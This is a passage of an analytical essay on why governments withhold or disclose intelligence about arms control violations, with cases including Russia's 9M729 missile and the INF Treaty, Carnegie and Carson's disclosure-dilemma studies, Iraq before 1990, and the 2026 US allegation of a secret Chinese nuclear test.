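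Each flight looked legal by itself. Someone could see the violation only by knowing that both launchers had fired the same missile, which a map of the flights would not show. Analysts might have learned this by matching telemetry from the two sets of tests, by photographing the same missile at both launchers, or from documents or a person inside the program. The Diplomat wrote that proof would presumably require advanced methods such as telemetry intercepts, and that the need to protect sources and methods was probably why the Obama administration had not published the story.

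Announcing that the missiles were the same would reveal to Russia that the United States had a way to recognize the missile. Russian investigators could then look for whatever the two sets of tests had in common. If, for example, 300 people had worked on the fixed-launcher tests, 200 on the mobile-launcher tests and 40 on both, investigators would look first at those 40 and at any radio signals the missile sent during both sets of tests.

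Proving the missile's range in public was also risky. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the greatest distance it could fly before running out of fuel. But a cruise missile can turn in flight or stop short, so a single flight is unlikely to show its maximum range. Analysts also need estimates of its fuel and weight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Publishing those estimates would show Russia how much the Americans knew about the missile's internal design.

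### Disclosure in steps

This table lists the main disclosures, most of them from the Congressional Research Service's account.

| Date | Audience | What American officials disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2011 | Congress | Concerns about the missile tests |
| May 2013 | Russia | The first private protest |
| January 2014 | NATO allies | The same concerns, in a NATO arms control committee |
| July 2014 | Public | Russia had violated the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, which they did not name |
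| 2015 | Public | The ban covered every missile and launcher of this type |
| March 2017 | Public | Russia had deployed the missile |
| 2017 | Public | The kinds of information they had given Russia, and two missiles that were not the one in question |
| Late 2017 | Public | The missile's Russian designator, 9M729 |
| November 30, 2018 | Public | The two sets of tests, the design bureau and a rough timeline |

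The State Department made the July 2014 charge in its annual report on arms control compliance. The report stated the finding without giving the evidence for it, as Reagan's public reports had done in the 1980s.

Officials sounded much surer than the report's few details could support. Later that year, according to the Arms Control Association's *INF Treaty Impasse*, Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that "the evidence is conclusive" and that Russia had tested "this ground-based system" well into the banned ranges. He denied that the United States had mistaken a sea-based missile for a ground-based one. Anyone listening would have pictured a mobile launcher firing a missile more than 500 kilometers. If Coats's later account is right, the long flights came from a fixed launcher, so Russia could truthfully deny that a mobile launcher had fired the missile that far.

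Outside experts guessed at the missile's identity. A Brookings analysis treated the R-500, a cruise missile, as the more serious concern, but noted that open sources contained little hard information about it. Others suspected the RS-26, a ballistic missile. The State Department ruled out both in its 2017 report. In February of that year, when newspapers reported that Russia had deployed the missile, Bodner (2017), in *Russia’s Alleged Nuclear Missile Treaty Violation*, still complained of vague allegations and scant details from anonymous sources.

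### What Washington told Moscow

The United States gave Moscow more information than it gave the public. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, worked on the problem with Russian officials for more than a year before the July 2014 charge. President Obama wrote to President Vladimir Putin when the charge came out. That December, Gottemoeller told Congress that the Russians had received "certain key pieces of information," according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's hearing record, *Russian Arms Control Cheating and the Administration’s Responses* (2015).

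By 2017 the information Washington had privately given Russia included the Russian designator for the vehicle that carried the launcher, the names of the companies that developed and built the missile, and the coordinates of the tests. Satellites can supply coordinates, but a designator more likely comes from a document, a conversation or a person. Washington had therefore accepted some risk to its sources by sharing these details, even privately.

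The Russians said they could not tell which missile the Americans meant. Gottemoeller answered that they had enough information to find it in their own records, according to the record of a second hearing (House Armed Services Committee, 2016). At that hearing, Representative William Keating worried that Russia could deny the charge, ask for more information, and so learn about American sources. Coats later said that for five years Russia had denied wrongdoing, accused the United States of violations, and demanded more information to find out how the Americans had detected the missile.

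Russia's demand for proof shows little by itself, since an innocent government would also ask for it. But such a government could have searched its records for tests at the coordinates it had received and explained them. Coats said that Russia still refused to answer questions about the flights from the fixed launcher.

The treaty's forum for such complaints was the Special Verification Commission. Gottemoeller said in 2014 that the administration wanted to raise the issue at a higher level than the commission's routine channels. A year later she said a meeting would be worthwhile only if the Russians showed some sign of acknowledging the missile. She also pointed out that other former Soviet states, such as Belarus and Ukraine, would take part, so any evidence shown there would have reached more governments. The commission finally met in November 2016 and December 2017 but made no progress.

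### Naming the missile

According to Coats, Russia acknowledged that the missile existed only after the Americans published its name, 9M729. Russia said the missile could not reach the treaty's lower limit of 500 kilometers. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, later called it an upgraded missile for the Iskander-M, a short-range system. He said Russia had tested it to its maximum range on September 18, 2017, and it had flown less than 480 kilometers.

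Andrea Thompson, Gottemoeller's successor, told reporters that Russia had gone from denying that the missile existed to claiming that it complied with the treaty, according to the State Department's *Briefing on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF)* (2018). Outsiders could check this reversal without seeing any intelligence. It made Russia's other denials harder to believe, but it did not prove that the missile could fly more than 500 kilometers, because governments hide legal weapons too.

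Disclosing evidence in steps can catch a violator in a false denial, as it did here. It also lets the accuser stop if it seems to be losing a source as a result. But the violator can change its story to fit each new fact. Russia had an explanation ready for the name, and it kept denying the charge when Coats described the tests a year later.

Russian officials also kept claiming that they had seen no proof. Nikolai Patrushev, the head of Russia's Security Council, said he could not name a single piece of evidence that the Americans had presented. VOA's *Russia Falsely Claims the U.S. Never Presented Evidence of INF Treaty Violation* rated this false. VOA is an American government broadcaster, but Ryabkov had himself described detailed technical discussions with the United States about the missile.

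### How the allies came around

NATO governments wanted the treaty to survive and had the most to fear from the missile, but some at first found the American evidence unconvincing. Washington took more than three years to persuade its allies, according to the Arms Control Association's *The INF Treaty*. Gottemoeller and McKeon had briefed them since 2014 and were helping them make their own assessments. Shortly before the alliance reached its formal finding, Jens Stoltenberg, NATO's secretary general, still told reporters only that a violation was "the most plausible explanation," PBS reported. He based this on American intelligence and on Russia's reluctance to discuss the missile.

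German specialists had stronger doubts. German Foreign Policy's *Farewell to the INF Treaty (II)*, an article on a partisan website, cited a German government academy's complaint that the United States was withholding "tangible evidence" for reasons of national security. A second German institute pointed out that Russia could legally test sea-based missiles from fixed launchers at the same site. This objection was sensible, and the United States could answer it only by disclosing that Russia had fired the same missile from a mobile launcher.

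Allies began to corroborate the American charge publicly within a few weeks of President Trump's October 20, 2018 announcement that the United States would leave the treaty. On November 28 the Dutch government told its parliament that it could "independently confirm" that Russia had developed the missile and was introducing it. Eckel (2018), in *Standoff Over INF Treaty Enters New Phase*, noted that the Netherlands would be the first ally to corroborate the charge publicly. He also cited a *Der Spiegel* report that American officials had given allies raw intelligence, including satellite imagery of a flight.

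Coats spoke two days after the Dutch letter. On December 4, NATO's foreign ministers declared Russia in "material breach," according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty* (2018), and the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply.

The raw intelligence probably helped, but the allies had other reasons to agree. Germany and others had criticized Trump's decision and called for one more chance for diplomacy. *NATO's Stance in the INF Treaty Crisis*, an analysis from the Polish institute PISM, attributes the 60-day delay to such calls. Some allies may have endorsed the finding partly to obtain the delay or to keep the alliance united. The Dutch confirmation is better evidence because it came from a government with its own intelligence services, though the public could not see what those services had found.

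A commentary from Harvard's Belfer Center cited the fact that two administrations of different parties had made the same charge as evidence of their confidence in it. Their agreement shows that the charge did not come only from Trump's dislike of the treaty. But both administrations relied on the same intelligence agencies, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### The inspection that did not happen

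Inspections might have settled the question without exposing anyone's sources. A January 2018 opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) proposed that Russia cover anything unrelated to the missile's range and let American experts examine the size of its fuel tanks.

Russia refused an inspection that December. Ryabkov said an inspection was not justified politically or technically and called the American requests "extremely intrusive," according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (2018). He said any inspections should take place in both countries. Russia had long claimed that American missile defense launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

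At a meeting in Geneva on January 15, 2019, Russia reportedly offered to display the missile if the United States would demonstrate that the launchers in Romania could not be converted. The Americans declined. Thompson said that an inspection would not let them "confirm the distance that missile can travel," and insisted that Russia destroy the missile. Weeks earlier, she had said that Russia could instead modify it to meet the range limit.

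The American refusal had a reasonable basis. Russia could have displayed a version with a small fuel tank, and under the treaty a single violating missile made its whole type illegal. But a thorough examination might have revealed a fuel tank too large to fit Russia's account, and by refusing, the United States gave up the chance to show allies evidence other than its own intelligence.

On January 23 Russia showed foreign military attachés and reporters the missile's canister. It said the missile was slightly longer than an older one because it had a larger warhead and guidance system. Officials from the United States and other NATO countries stayed away and called the event a publicity exercise. The United States and Russia both suspended the treaty on February 2, and it ended on August 2.

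### What the secrecy protected

Secrecy was easiest to justify while Russia was still testing. Coats said the main flight test program ended by 2015, and the Americans needed to compare several tests to understand what they were seeing. If they had explained their reasoning in 2013, Russia could have encrypted more signals, kept the two sets of tests further apart or looked for an informer. The Obama administration therefore had good reason to leave the tests out of its first public charge.

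The need to compare tests can also explain why American agencies were slow to suspect a violation. Gottemoeller said that they saw cruise missile tests in 2008 but had no indication until the end of 2011 that the missile might violate the treaty. Republican members of Congress suspected that the administration had hidden the problem to help New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the Senate approved in December 2010. The two-test method supports Gottemoeller's account, since the early flights would have looked like legal tests of a naval missile. It does not explain why the Americans waited from late 2011 until May 2013 to confront Russia. Gottemoeller attributed the time taken to reach a formal finding to intelligence analysis, diplomacy and a review by several agencies.

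The case for withholding details was weaker after 2015. By the time of the 2017 report, Russia had already received the launcher vehicle's designator and the test coordinates, so keeping them from the public did little to hide them from Russian investigators. Withholding the missile's name may still have protected whoever supplied it. But the name was the most useful fact the United States published before Coats spoke, and it is hard to see why its release had to wait until late 2017. Until then Russia could claim not to know which missile the United States meant, and outside experts could not test that claim.

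Officials also had serious diplomatic reasons for keeping quiet that had nothing to do with protecting sources. The Obama administration wanted Russia to return to the treaty, which public humiliation would have made harder. It feared that an American withdrawal would make Russia's missile legal, and its allies agreed. Vivid evidence would probably have strengthened members of Congress who were already asking why only the United States was obeying the treaty. Representative Jim Cooper, a Democrat, worried that the public hearings helped the Russians more than the Americans.

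Earlier publicity might not have saved the treaty, since Russia kept the missile even after the Americans named it and NATO endorsed the charge. The main benefit of going public sooner would have been to give allies and the public time to judge the evidence before the United States acted on it. Coats gave his explanation 41 days after Trump announced the withdrawal. The State Department published a fuller compliance report on August 22, 2019, which was 20 days after the treaty ended. *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* (Bugos, 2019) described the report as adding background on Russia's use of the testing exception.

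## What researchers found when they tested the explanation, 2018 onward

A dispute like the one over Russia's 9M729 missile can show why one government withheld its evidence, but not how often governments do so to protect their sources rather than for some other reason. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, who named the disclosure dilemma, compared many nuclear cases to find out. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), they argued that governments hide some violations because the news might lead other countries to break the rule too. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), they argued that governments often want to reveal violations but fear losing their sources and methods.

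### Do governments share more when inspectors can keep secrets?

The disclosure dilemma arises when only one or a few governments have seen a violation. In their book, Carnegie and Carson expect such a government to look for an international body that can judge the evidence and keep it secret. If none exists, they expect the government to stay silent most of the time.

Briefing trusted allies rarely solves the problem, because a government usually has to convince more countries than it trusts. In Carnegie and Carson's example, the United States might trust only a few members of the IAEA's Board, such as Britain and Australia, with raw intelligence, but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia.

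An international body with a sound confidentiality system and a reputation for neutral, technical judgment can help, because others may accept its conclusions without seeing the evidence. It can help even if its secrecy is imperfect. One official told Carnegie and Carson that member governments expected a few countries known for cyber espionage to get into some of his organization's systems. The systems were still useful because they kept the material from everyone else.

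Carnegie and Carson cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States published photographs of Soviet missiles, to show that the fear of exposure is real. In March 1963 the CIA director circulated a damage assessment and wrote that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection. The CIA had an interest in saying so, but it was writing to other officials who could ask for details.

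If the theory is right, governments should give an international body more intelligence, especially about their rivals, when it gets better at keeping secrets. Violations should then become rarer, because governments will expect to be caught. Carnegie and Carson tested both predictions on the IAEA. They used new data on the intelligence governments had given the agency and analyzed all the nuclear proliferation cases they could identify. They found that strengthening the agency's protection of intelligence led to more sharing and to fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

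The same pattern could have other causes. According to the description of Carnegie and Carson's replication data, their source files came from the CIA's public reading room, the IAEA, the U.S. National Archives and two collections of historical documents. A tip that never reached a public file would be missing from the data. If officials became more willing to talk about tips after 1991, recorded sharing would rise even if actual sharing did not.

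The end of the Cold War is a bigger difficulty. Carnegie and Carson think it created the political room for the IAEA's reforms, but it also made it easier for governments to act together against countries such as Iraq and North Korea. That change alone could have increased intelligence sharing and discouraged secret facilities. The IAEA was also gaining new inspection powers in the same years. There have been few nuclear weapons programs, so a handful of cases can change a statistical result.

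The United States also shared some of its most sensitive evidence before the IAEA had a formal confidentiality system. In 1989, according to the appendix to Carnegie and Carson's 2018 article, American officials told South Korean, Soviet and Chinese leaders about a building at Yongbyon that looked like a plant for extracting plutonium. In 1993 the IAEA's Board saw American satellite pictures of North Korea, four years before it approved the confidentiality system. Better protection probably encouraged sharing, but a government that badly wants to stop a weapons program may share evidence without it. The evidence that sharing reduced the number of suspected facilities is weaker, because many other changes could have done the same.

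Confidentiality systems also give governments with good intelligence influence over who is scrutinized, and Carnegie and Carson expect these governments to share evidence against rivals and withhold evidence against friends. *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of their book, reports that the United States gives the IAEA more intelligence than any other country does, and that the agency has therefore examined Iran more closely than Pakistan, an American ally. American intelligence can't be the whole explanation, because Pakistan never joined the NPT, so the IAEA has much less right to inspect its nuclear program.

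### Hiding a violation to protect the rule

In their 2018 article, Carnegie and Carson argue that governments may also withhold evidence because publicizing violations can damage the rule itself. They describe two ways this can happen. In the threat mechanism, a country that learns of a neighbor's secret weapons program may feel threatened and start its own. In the pessimism mechanism, a country that learns that many others are cheating may conclude that the rule matters less than it thought and that breaking it would bring little disgrace.

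The formal version of the argument is a game with three players. The violator decides whether to break the rule. The enforcer, usually the United States, sees what the violator did and decides whether to publicize it. If it does, the violator can back down and be forgiven or carry on and be punished. The onlooker, which knows only what the enforcer reveals, then decides whether to break the rule too.

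As an illustration, suppose the onlooker values each country that obeys the rule, including itself, at 10 points. Having its own weapon is worth 4 points, plus another 9 for being able to match the violator if the violator is armed.

| What the violator does | Onlooker's score if it obeys | Onlooker's score if it arms |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the rule | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 4 = 14 |
| Arms | 10 | 4 + 9 = 13 |

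The onlooker will therefore obey if the violator does and arm if it knows that the violator has armed. Suppose also that the enforcer gets 10 points for each country that obeys and loses 1 point for hiding a violation. If the violator will not back down and the enforcer publicizes the violation, no country obeys and the enforcer gets 0. If the enforcer hides the violation and the onlooker keeps obeying, the enforcer gets 9.

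Hiding a violation is not worthwhile if publicity would make the violator back down, because the enforcer would get 20 by revealing it. Hiding is also not worthwhile if the onlooker would obey the rule regardless, because the enforcer would get 10 by revealing the violation and 9 by hiding it.

The enforcer's silence works only if the onlooker is unsure what it means. With these numbers, obeying earns the onlooker 6 points more than arming if the violator is innocent and 3 points less if the violator has secretly armed. So the onlooker keeps obeying as long as it thinks the chance of a hidden violation is below two in three. In the version of the model where the onlooker knows how much the violator wants weapons and how hard the enforcer can punish the violator, the onlooker can work out what happened, and the enforcer gains nothing by hiding the violation.

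In an extension of Carnegie and Carson's game, repeated hiding also stops working eventually. The onlooker receives some independent information over time and becomes too suspicious for the enforcer's silence to reassure it, so the enforcer has to reveal the violations it finds. Carnegie and Carson suggest that governments may have strengthened the IAEA after 1991 partly because the United States had hidden several violations.

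Two of their assumptions limit what the model can explain. The first is that the enforcer cannot accuse an innocent country, although they think relaxing this would not change the basic results. The American case against Iraq in 2003 shows that a government can make a false accusation even without lying. The second is that a country's willingness to obey does not depend on how many others obey. The model therefore includes only the threat mechanism, and evidence for the pessimism mechanism has to come from historical documents.

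### Thirteen secret programs

Carnegie and Carson examined 13 secret nuclear weapons programs that were active after 1967. For each, they used American documents to judge whether officials expected the country to back down and how likely those officials thought other countries were to follow its example.

| Officials expected the country to | Risk that others would follow | Programs | What the United States did |
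|---|---|---|---|
| Resist | High | Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990 | Hid them |
| Resist | Low | Brazil, Argentina | Revealed them |
| Back down | High | North Korea, Taiwan, South Korea, Iraq after 1990 | Revealed them |
| Back down | Low | Algeria, Libya | Revealed them |

Israel is the clearest case of hiding. By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and that they could not make it give the weapon up. They feared that Egypt and Syria would ask for Soviet nuclear protection if the weapon became public. A State Department planning memo warned that publicity would also make other countries able to build nuclear weapons more likely to do so and less likely to sign the NPT. In July 1969 Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself." That September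 Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep Israel's nuclear status secret.

The *New York Times* reported in July 1970 that the United States assumed Israel had the bomb, but officials had expected leaks. They wanted to keep the weapon from becoming an established fact that other governments would have to respond to.

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and called it peaceful. American intelligence analysts privately predicted that India would go on to make weapons in secret. The State Department nevertheless told its embassy in New Delhi to answer reporters in a "low-key" tone. According to a classified 1985 review, ambiguity about India's weapons had helped the NPT because its members "can pretend nothing has happened."

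American officials changed course on South Africa. In 1977, when the United States thought pressure would work, it helped organize threats from several countries to stop a South African nuclear test and then took credit in public. After detecting what may have been a test in 1979, American officials worried that publicity would encourage other countries to get weapons. By the 1980s they had little hope of reversing the program and quietly pressed South Africa to keep it hidden.

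The South Korean program was the opposite. In 1975 the United States feared that a South Korean bomb would alarm Japan and North Korea, but it expected South Korea to give way because the country depended on American protection, loans and trade. U.S. officials consulted the countries that might supply nuclear equipment and anonymously gave the story to newspapers. South Korea suspended the program in December 1976.

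These files make it hard to believe that governments hide violations only to protect sources. In the documents quoted on Israel and India, officials discussed what other countries would do if they learned the truth. The officials were writing for one another, so they had less reason to invent a respectable motive.

The 13 cases are weaker evidence about treaty violations specifically, because Iraq was the only one of the five countries in the hidden group that belonged to the NPT at the time. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and South Africa joined only after ending its program. Carnegie and Carson count them because American officials thought any new nuclear arsenal would weaken the rule.

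They also count a program as publicized if the United States shared its information privately with other governments. Under that definition, secretly briefing a few allies counts the same as publishing photographs, so the cases can't explain why governments so often tell allies more than they tell the public.

All 13 cases fit the theory, but Carnegie and Carson had to judge both the conditions and the outcomes. The Iraq case shows how much these judgments can matter. They say Iraq was unlikely to comply before 1990 and likely to comply afterward, and that the risk of imitation was high in both periods. They quote the same 1979 intelligence assessment for that risk both times.

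Pakistan fits several explanations. In their book, Carnegie and Carson use American silence about Pakistan's nuclear program in 1978 as an example of the disclosure dilemma. In their 2018 article, they treat Pakistan as a case of protecting the rule, but concede that the Reagan administration had another strong reason for silence, since publicity would have triggered sanctions required by Congress against a Cold War partner. American officials had also given France intelligence about Pakistan's plans to persuade the French to stop supplying a nuclear plant, so they evidently did not consider the risk to sources too great when disclosure served a purpose.

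A government that hides a violation to protect the rule can't give its real reason for staying silent without revealing the violation. "Sources and methods" is a convenient answer because it needs no further explanation. An official who uses it this way is offering a pretext, even if the real reason is defensible.

### What disclosure and inspection reveal about each side

Evidence of a violation also shows what the accuser's intelligence services can do, and a government may want others to know that. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* examines when states reveal secret military capabilities during long peacetime rivalries. Revealing a capability can impress an opponent, but it can also help the opponent counter the capability. Green and Long found that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it can be duplicated and when the opponent might not be able to counter it.

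A seismic network meets both conditions. If one station becomes useless, others can still record an explosion, and a country that tests a large bomb can't stop the ground from shaking. A spy in the weapons ministry meets neither, because the intelligence service may have no one else there and the ministry can arrest a spy it identifies. A government therefore needs a stronger justification for withholding seismic evidence than for withholding a spy's report.

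Green and Long drew their historical evidence from American efforts to track Soviet submarines during the Cold War. Holmes (2020) objected in *Article Review 145* that there are options between concealing and revealing. A navy can show that its missile is able to hit a distant ship without publishing the technical details. An intelligence service does much the same when it issues a sanitized release.

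The country under suspicion also has secrets to protect. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections thorough enough to prove that a country is obeying a treaty may also show how to attack it. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. A treaty works only if monitoring can deter cheating without giving the monitoring side a military advantage too large to resist using.

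Their model includes a test for whether a treaty can survive without inspections. Leaving out the discounting of future rewards, the treaty can deter cheating if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the treaty can offer for good behavior, G is what the cheater gains by becoming armed, and k is the cost of trying. The cheater loses the reward if it is caught, and also if it succeeds, because everyone can then see that it is armed.

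Suppose λ is 0.2, S is 15, G is 30 and k is 1, so the temptation to cheat is 5. If satellites and spies have a 20 percent chance of detecting an attempt, the expected loss from cheating is 5.4 and the treaty holds. If the cheater learns how to avoid one of those sources and the chance falls to 10 percent, the expected loss is only 4.2. Disclosing the wrong detail could therefore make cheating worthwhile. Inspectors might raise the chance of detection to 50 percent and the expected loss to 9, but only if the inspected country lets them in.

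Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have shown how weak its forces were, while France wanted them to keep watch on Germany. The most successful agreements of those years limited large warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, most Soviet-American agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

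In their account, Iraq's refusals made it look guilty, although it was mainly protecting its government from a real American effort to remove it. So a refusal to open a site is weak evidence of a violation by itself. It is stronger evidence if the country also rejects arrangements that would protect its unrelated secrets, such as covering equipment or limiting where inspectors may go.

### Telling a real reason from a pretext

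These studies and the earlier cases suggest four questions for judging a particular refusal to show evidence, though none of the studies offers a checklist.

*Did the violator already know about the collection method?* Carnegie and Carson say that disclosure does little harm if the other side already knows how the information was collected, can't do anything about it, or will soon find out anyway. The recordings of the Soviet pilot in 1983 are an example, since the Soviets knew that others could hear that frequency. The question has to be about the particular detail a government is withholding, such as the sharpness of a satellite's pictures, rather than the satellite's existence.

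If a government can remove the sensitive details from its evidence and still support its charge of a treaty violation, the need to protect sources explains only why it withheld those details. The government may answer that heavy editing would have left the charge unconvincing. But if it eventually publishes a version that could have been ready much earlier, its claim that no safe version existed looks weak.

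Judgments about what must be withheld to protect sources and methods can be unreliable. Lewis (2004) found an example in *Tracking the Dragon*, a collection of old intelligence estimates on China that the American government released in 2004. A 1971 estimate included a table of China's first 11 nuclear tests, but reviewers had removed everything except the date and the method of delivery. In the collection's introduction, Robert Suettinger, a career intelligence analyst, defended the heavy cuts to papers on China's nuclear program. He wrote that much of the information came from collection programs, particularly satellite photography, that were still relevant.

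Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on China's nuclear weapons, found an unredacted copy of the same table in another declassified document. The columns missing from the first version gave each test's explosive power and purpose. American analysts had estimated the power from seismic records and the purpose from radioactive fallout, so Suettinger's argument about satellite photographs could not explain these cuts. Lewis called many of the redactions ludicrous.

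Lewis's comparison gives no sign that the uncensored table did any harm. A possible defense of the cuts is that China knew how powerful its own tests had been, so the American estimates could have shown it how accurately the United States measured them. That might help a country planning to hide a test. But the estimates were more than 30 years old, and anyone could read them in the other document. Either the decision to cut them or the decision to release them must have been wrong.

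The comparison shows that a claim about sources can be wrong even when no one is trying to hide a weak case. It does not prove that anyone used sources and methods as a pretext. The reviewers who prepared the two documents may have followed different rules, and a cautious reviewer has more to fear from releasing too much than from cutting too much. Reviewers can also withhold material needlessly out of habit. Because the comparison covers only one table, it can't show how common such mistakes are.

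A government protecting a source should still be willing to show its evidence in secret to a few allies and legislators with security clearances. The Obama administration briefed Congress and NATO about the Russian missile long before it explained the charge in public, which supports its claim that it had real evidence. Fear of public exposure could not have been the reason Kissinger controlled what other senior officials could see about Soviet compliance. Secret briefings are not proof, however, because the government chooses what to show and the people it briefs may have no way to check it.

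*Did the secrecy end when policy changed?* If a government says for years that it can't release a fact and then releases it in the week when it wants support for sanctions or a war, the risk to the source was probably not why it withheld the fact. But a sensible government may also accept the loss of a source when the stakes rise, or disclose what it knows because it has already lost the source. Outsiders should therefore ask what else had changed. They may not learn the answer until the government releases its files, whereas they can often ask the other three questions during the dispute.

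### Applying the questions to Iraq in the 1980s

American policy toward Iraq before its invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 is a useful test because some internal documents are now public. Warning signs that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program appeared in 1985. By late 1989, a high-level American interagency assessment cited "strong evidence" that Iraq was aggressively pursuing nuclear weapons. According to the appendix by Carnegie and Carson, American leaders did not mention this progress in public or raise it with Iraq.

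American and British intelligence had a source to protect, because they learned about Iraq's purchases partly through companies involved in the trade, including Matrix Churchill. Iraq knew which companies it was buying from, but it may not have known that intelligence services were watching the purchases. Publishing a list of equipment and suppliers could have ended that access.

A sanitized release seems to have been possible, though. In July 1990, as Iraqi troops gathered on Kuwait's border, an American policy memo proposed giving allied and other governments information about Iraq's weapons and the networks that supplied them, and using "public diplomacy" to expose foreign firms that were helping Iraq. If officials were ready to expose the firms, they no longer thought protecting this channel justified withholding the information.

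The administration had told members of Congress about Iraq's progress in classified briefings, so it was not hiding the program from everyone. That counts in its favor, but it does not explain why officials failed to protest to Iraq in private, when they could have raised a general concern without mentioning any purchase.

The timing is the strongest evidence that protecting sources was not the main reason for the earlier silence. The proposal to publicize the program came when Iraq was threatening its neighbor, and nothing in the memo suggests that the intelligence had become safer to release. According to other documents, officials had kept quiet because they doubted that pressure would make Iraq stop, feared that its program would encourage Syria and Iran, and wanted more trade with Iraq.

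In the documents that Carnegie and Carson cite, American officials do not claim that they had to protect sources and methods, so this is not a proven case of pretext. Had they made that claim, it would have been partly true but still misleading.

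## Faster declassification and the alleged Chinese nuclear test, 2021 to 2026

In earlier disputes the United States usually released secret evidence long after the events it described. In late 2021 the American and British governments began publishing intelligence about Russia's invasion of Ukraine before it happened. Four years later the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test, but it published so little evidence that outside experts could neither confirm nor reject the charge.

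### Warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

In November 2021 President Joe Biden sent the CIA director, William Burns, to Moscow to tell Russian officials privately that the United States knew what they were preparing. American officials also briefed NATO allies. On December 3 the *Washington Post* described an unclassified American intelligence document that included satellite photographs and outlined plans for an offensive by as many as 175,000 Russian troops.

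In January 2022 the British government also released intelligence that Russia was considering Yevhen Murayev, a Ukrainian politician, to lead a puppet government in Kyiv. On February 3 American officials said that Russia might film a fake Ukrainian attack, with actors and corpses, as a pretext for war. Russia invaded on February 24.

Officials protected their sources mainly by publishing conclusions without the intercepts or reports behind them. Plenty of open-source evidence also confirmed part of the story. Commercial satellite companies had photographed the troops near the border, and local people had posted videos of tanks on trains, so Russia could not trace those facts to a spy.

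The claim about the fake video had no such support. When a reporter asked State Department spokesman Ned Price for evidence, Price answered in effect that the declassified statement was the evidence, and the reporter brought up Iraq.

Studies published since then, including Huw Dylan and Thomas Maguire's 2022 article in the journal *Survival* and a 2024 essay in *Foreign Affairs* by David Gioe and Michael Morell, generally credit the releases with helping to unite allies and spoil Russia's pretexts, but also warn of risks to sources and to the government's credibility. The releases did not stop the invasion, and even private briefings left many French and German officials doubting that Russia would attack on such a scale.

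In April 2022 NBC News reported that American officials, hoping to deter Russia, had publicized some intelligence in which they had little confidence, including a warning that Russia might be preparing to use chemical weapons. There is no public evidence that the United States lost a source because of the releases, but intelligence agencies would be unlikely to announce such a loss.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine confirmed the main warning within weeks, but a government that accuses another of a secret weapons test can't expect events to confirm its claim in the same way.

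### The charge against China

On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the U.S. under secretary of state for arms control, spoke to the Conference on Disarmament, an international negotiating forum in Geneva. He said that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on June 22, 2020, and had prepared for tests "with designated yields in the hundreds of tons." (Yield is the energy an explosion releases, measured as an equivalent weight of TNT.) He added that the Chinese military had muffled the explosions because it knew they violated test ban commitments.

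The charge takes up four sentences in the published text of the speech, DiNanno's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), and includes a date but no evidence.

American officials had hinted at Chinese nuclear testing for years. In 2019 the State Department said that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018" (Liang, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, 2026), but it did not call them violations. The department raised concerns again in April 2020, two months before the alleged test, and a Chinese spokesman replied that China remained committed to the test ban (Kimball, *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*, 2020). But TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* (2026) notes that the department's April 2025 report did not mention Chinese testing of the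 kind DiNanno described.

China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said that China had "never" engaged in activities that violate the test ban treaty, according to the Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

### The legal position

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is not in force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. China and the United States have signed the treaty but not ratified it.

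China therefore could not have broken the treaty as a full party to it. The American charge concerns weaker commitments. Under customary international law, a country that has signed a treaty should not defeat its purpose while ratification is pending, and China has also observed a voluntary moratorium on testing since 1996.

The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small, but does not define one. The United States has long read it as a "zero-yield" ban, which forbids any experiment that sets off a self-sustaining, or supercritical, chain reaction, even one that releases only a tiny amount of nuclear energy, as a briefing note from VCDNP (2026), a research center in Vienna, explains. Subcritical experiments, which do not start such a reaction, are allowed, and the United States conducts them in tunnels in Nevada. Liang writes that all the countries that negotiated the treaty shared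 this understanding, but two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, consider the lack of an agreed definition a real gap.

The treaty's organization in Vienna can already collect and analyze data, but it cannot send inspectors to Lop Nur, the Chinese test site in Xinjiang, because the treaty lacks the ratifications it needs to enter into force. If the treaty were in force, a member could request an inspection of the site and support the request with information from its national technical means.

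### What the instruments recorded

The organization, known as the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of seismic and other stations. On the day of DiNanno's speech, its head, Robert Floyd, said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion on June 22, 2020. The CTBTO (2026) added that the network can detect tests of about 500 tons or more, roughly 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Floyd's statement did not contradict the American charge, because a smaller or muffled test could have gone undetected.

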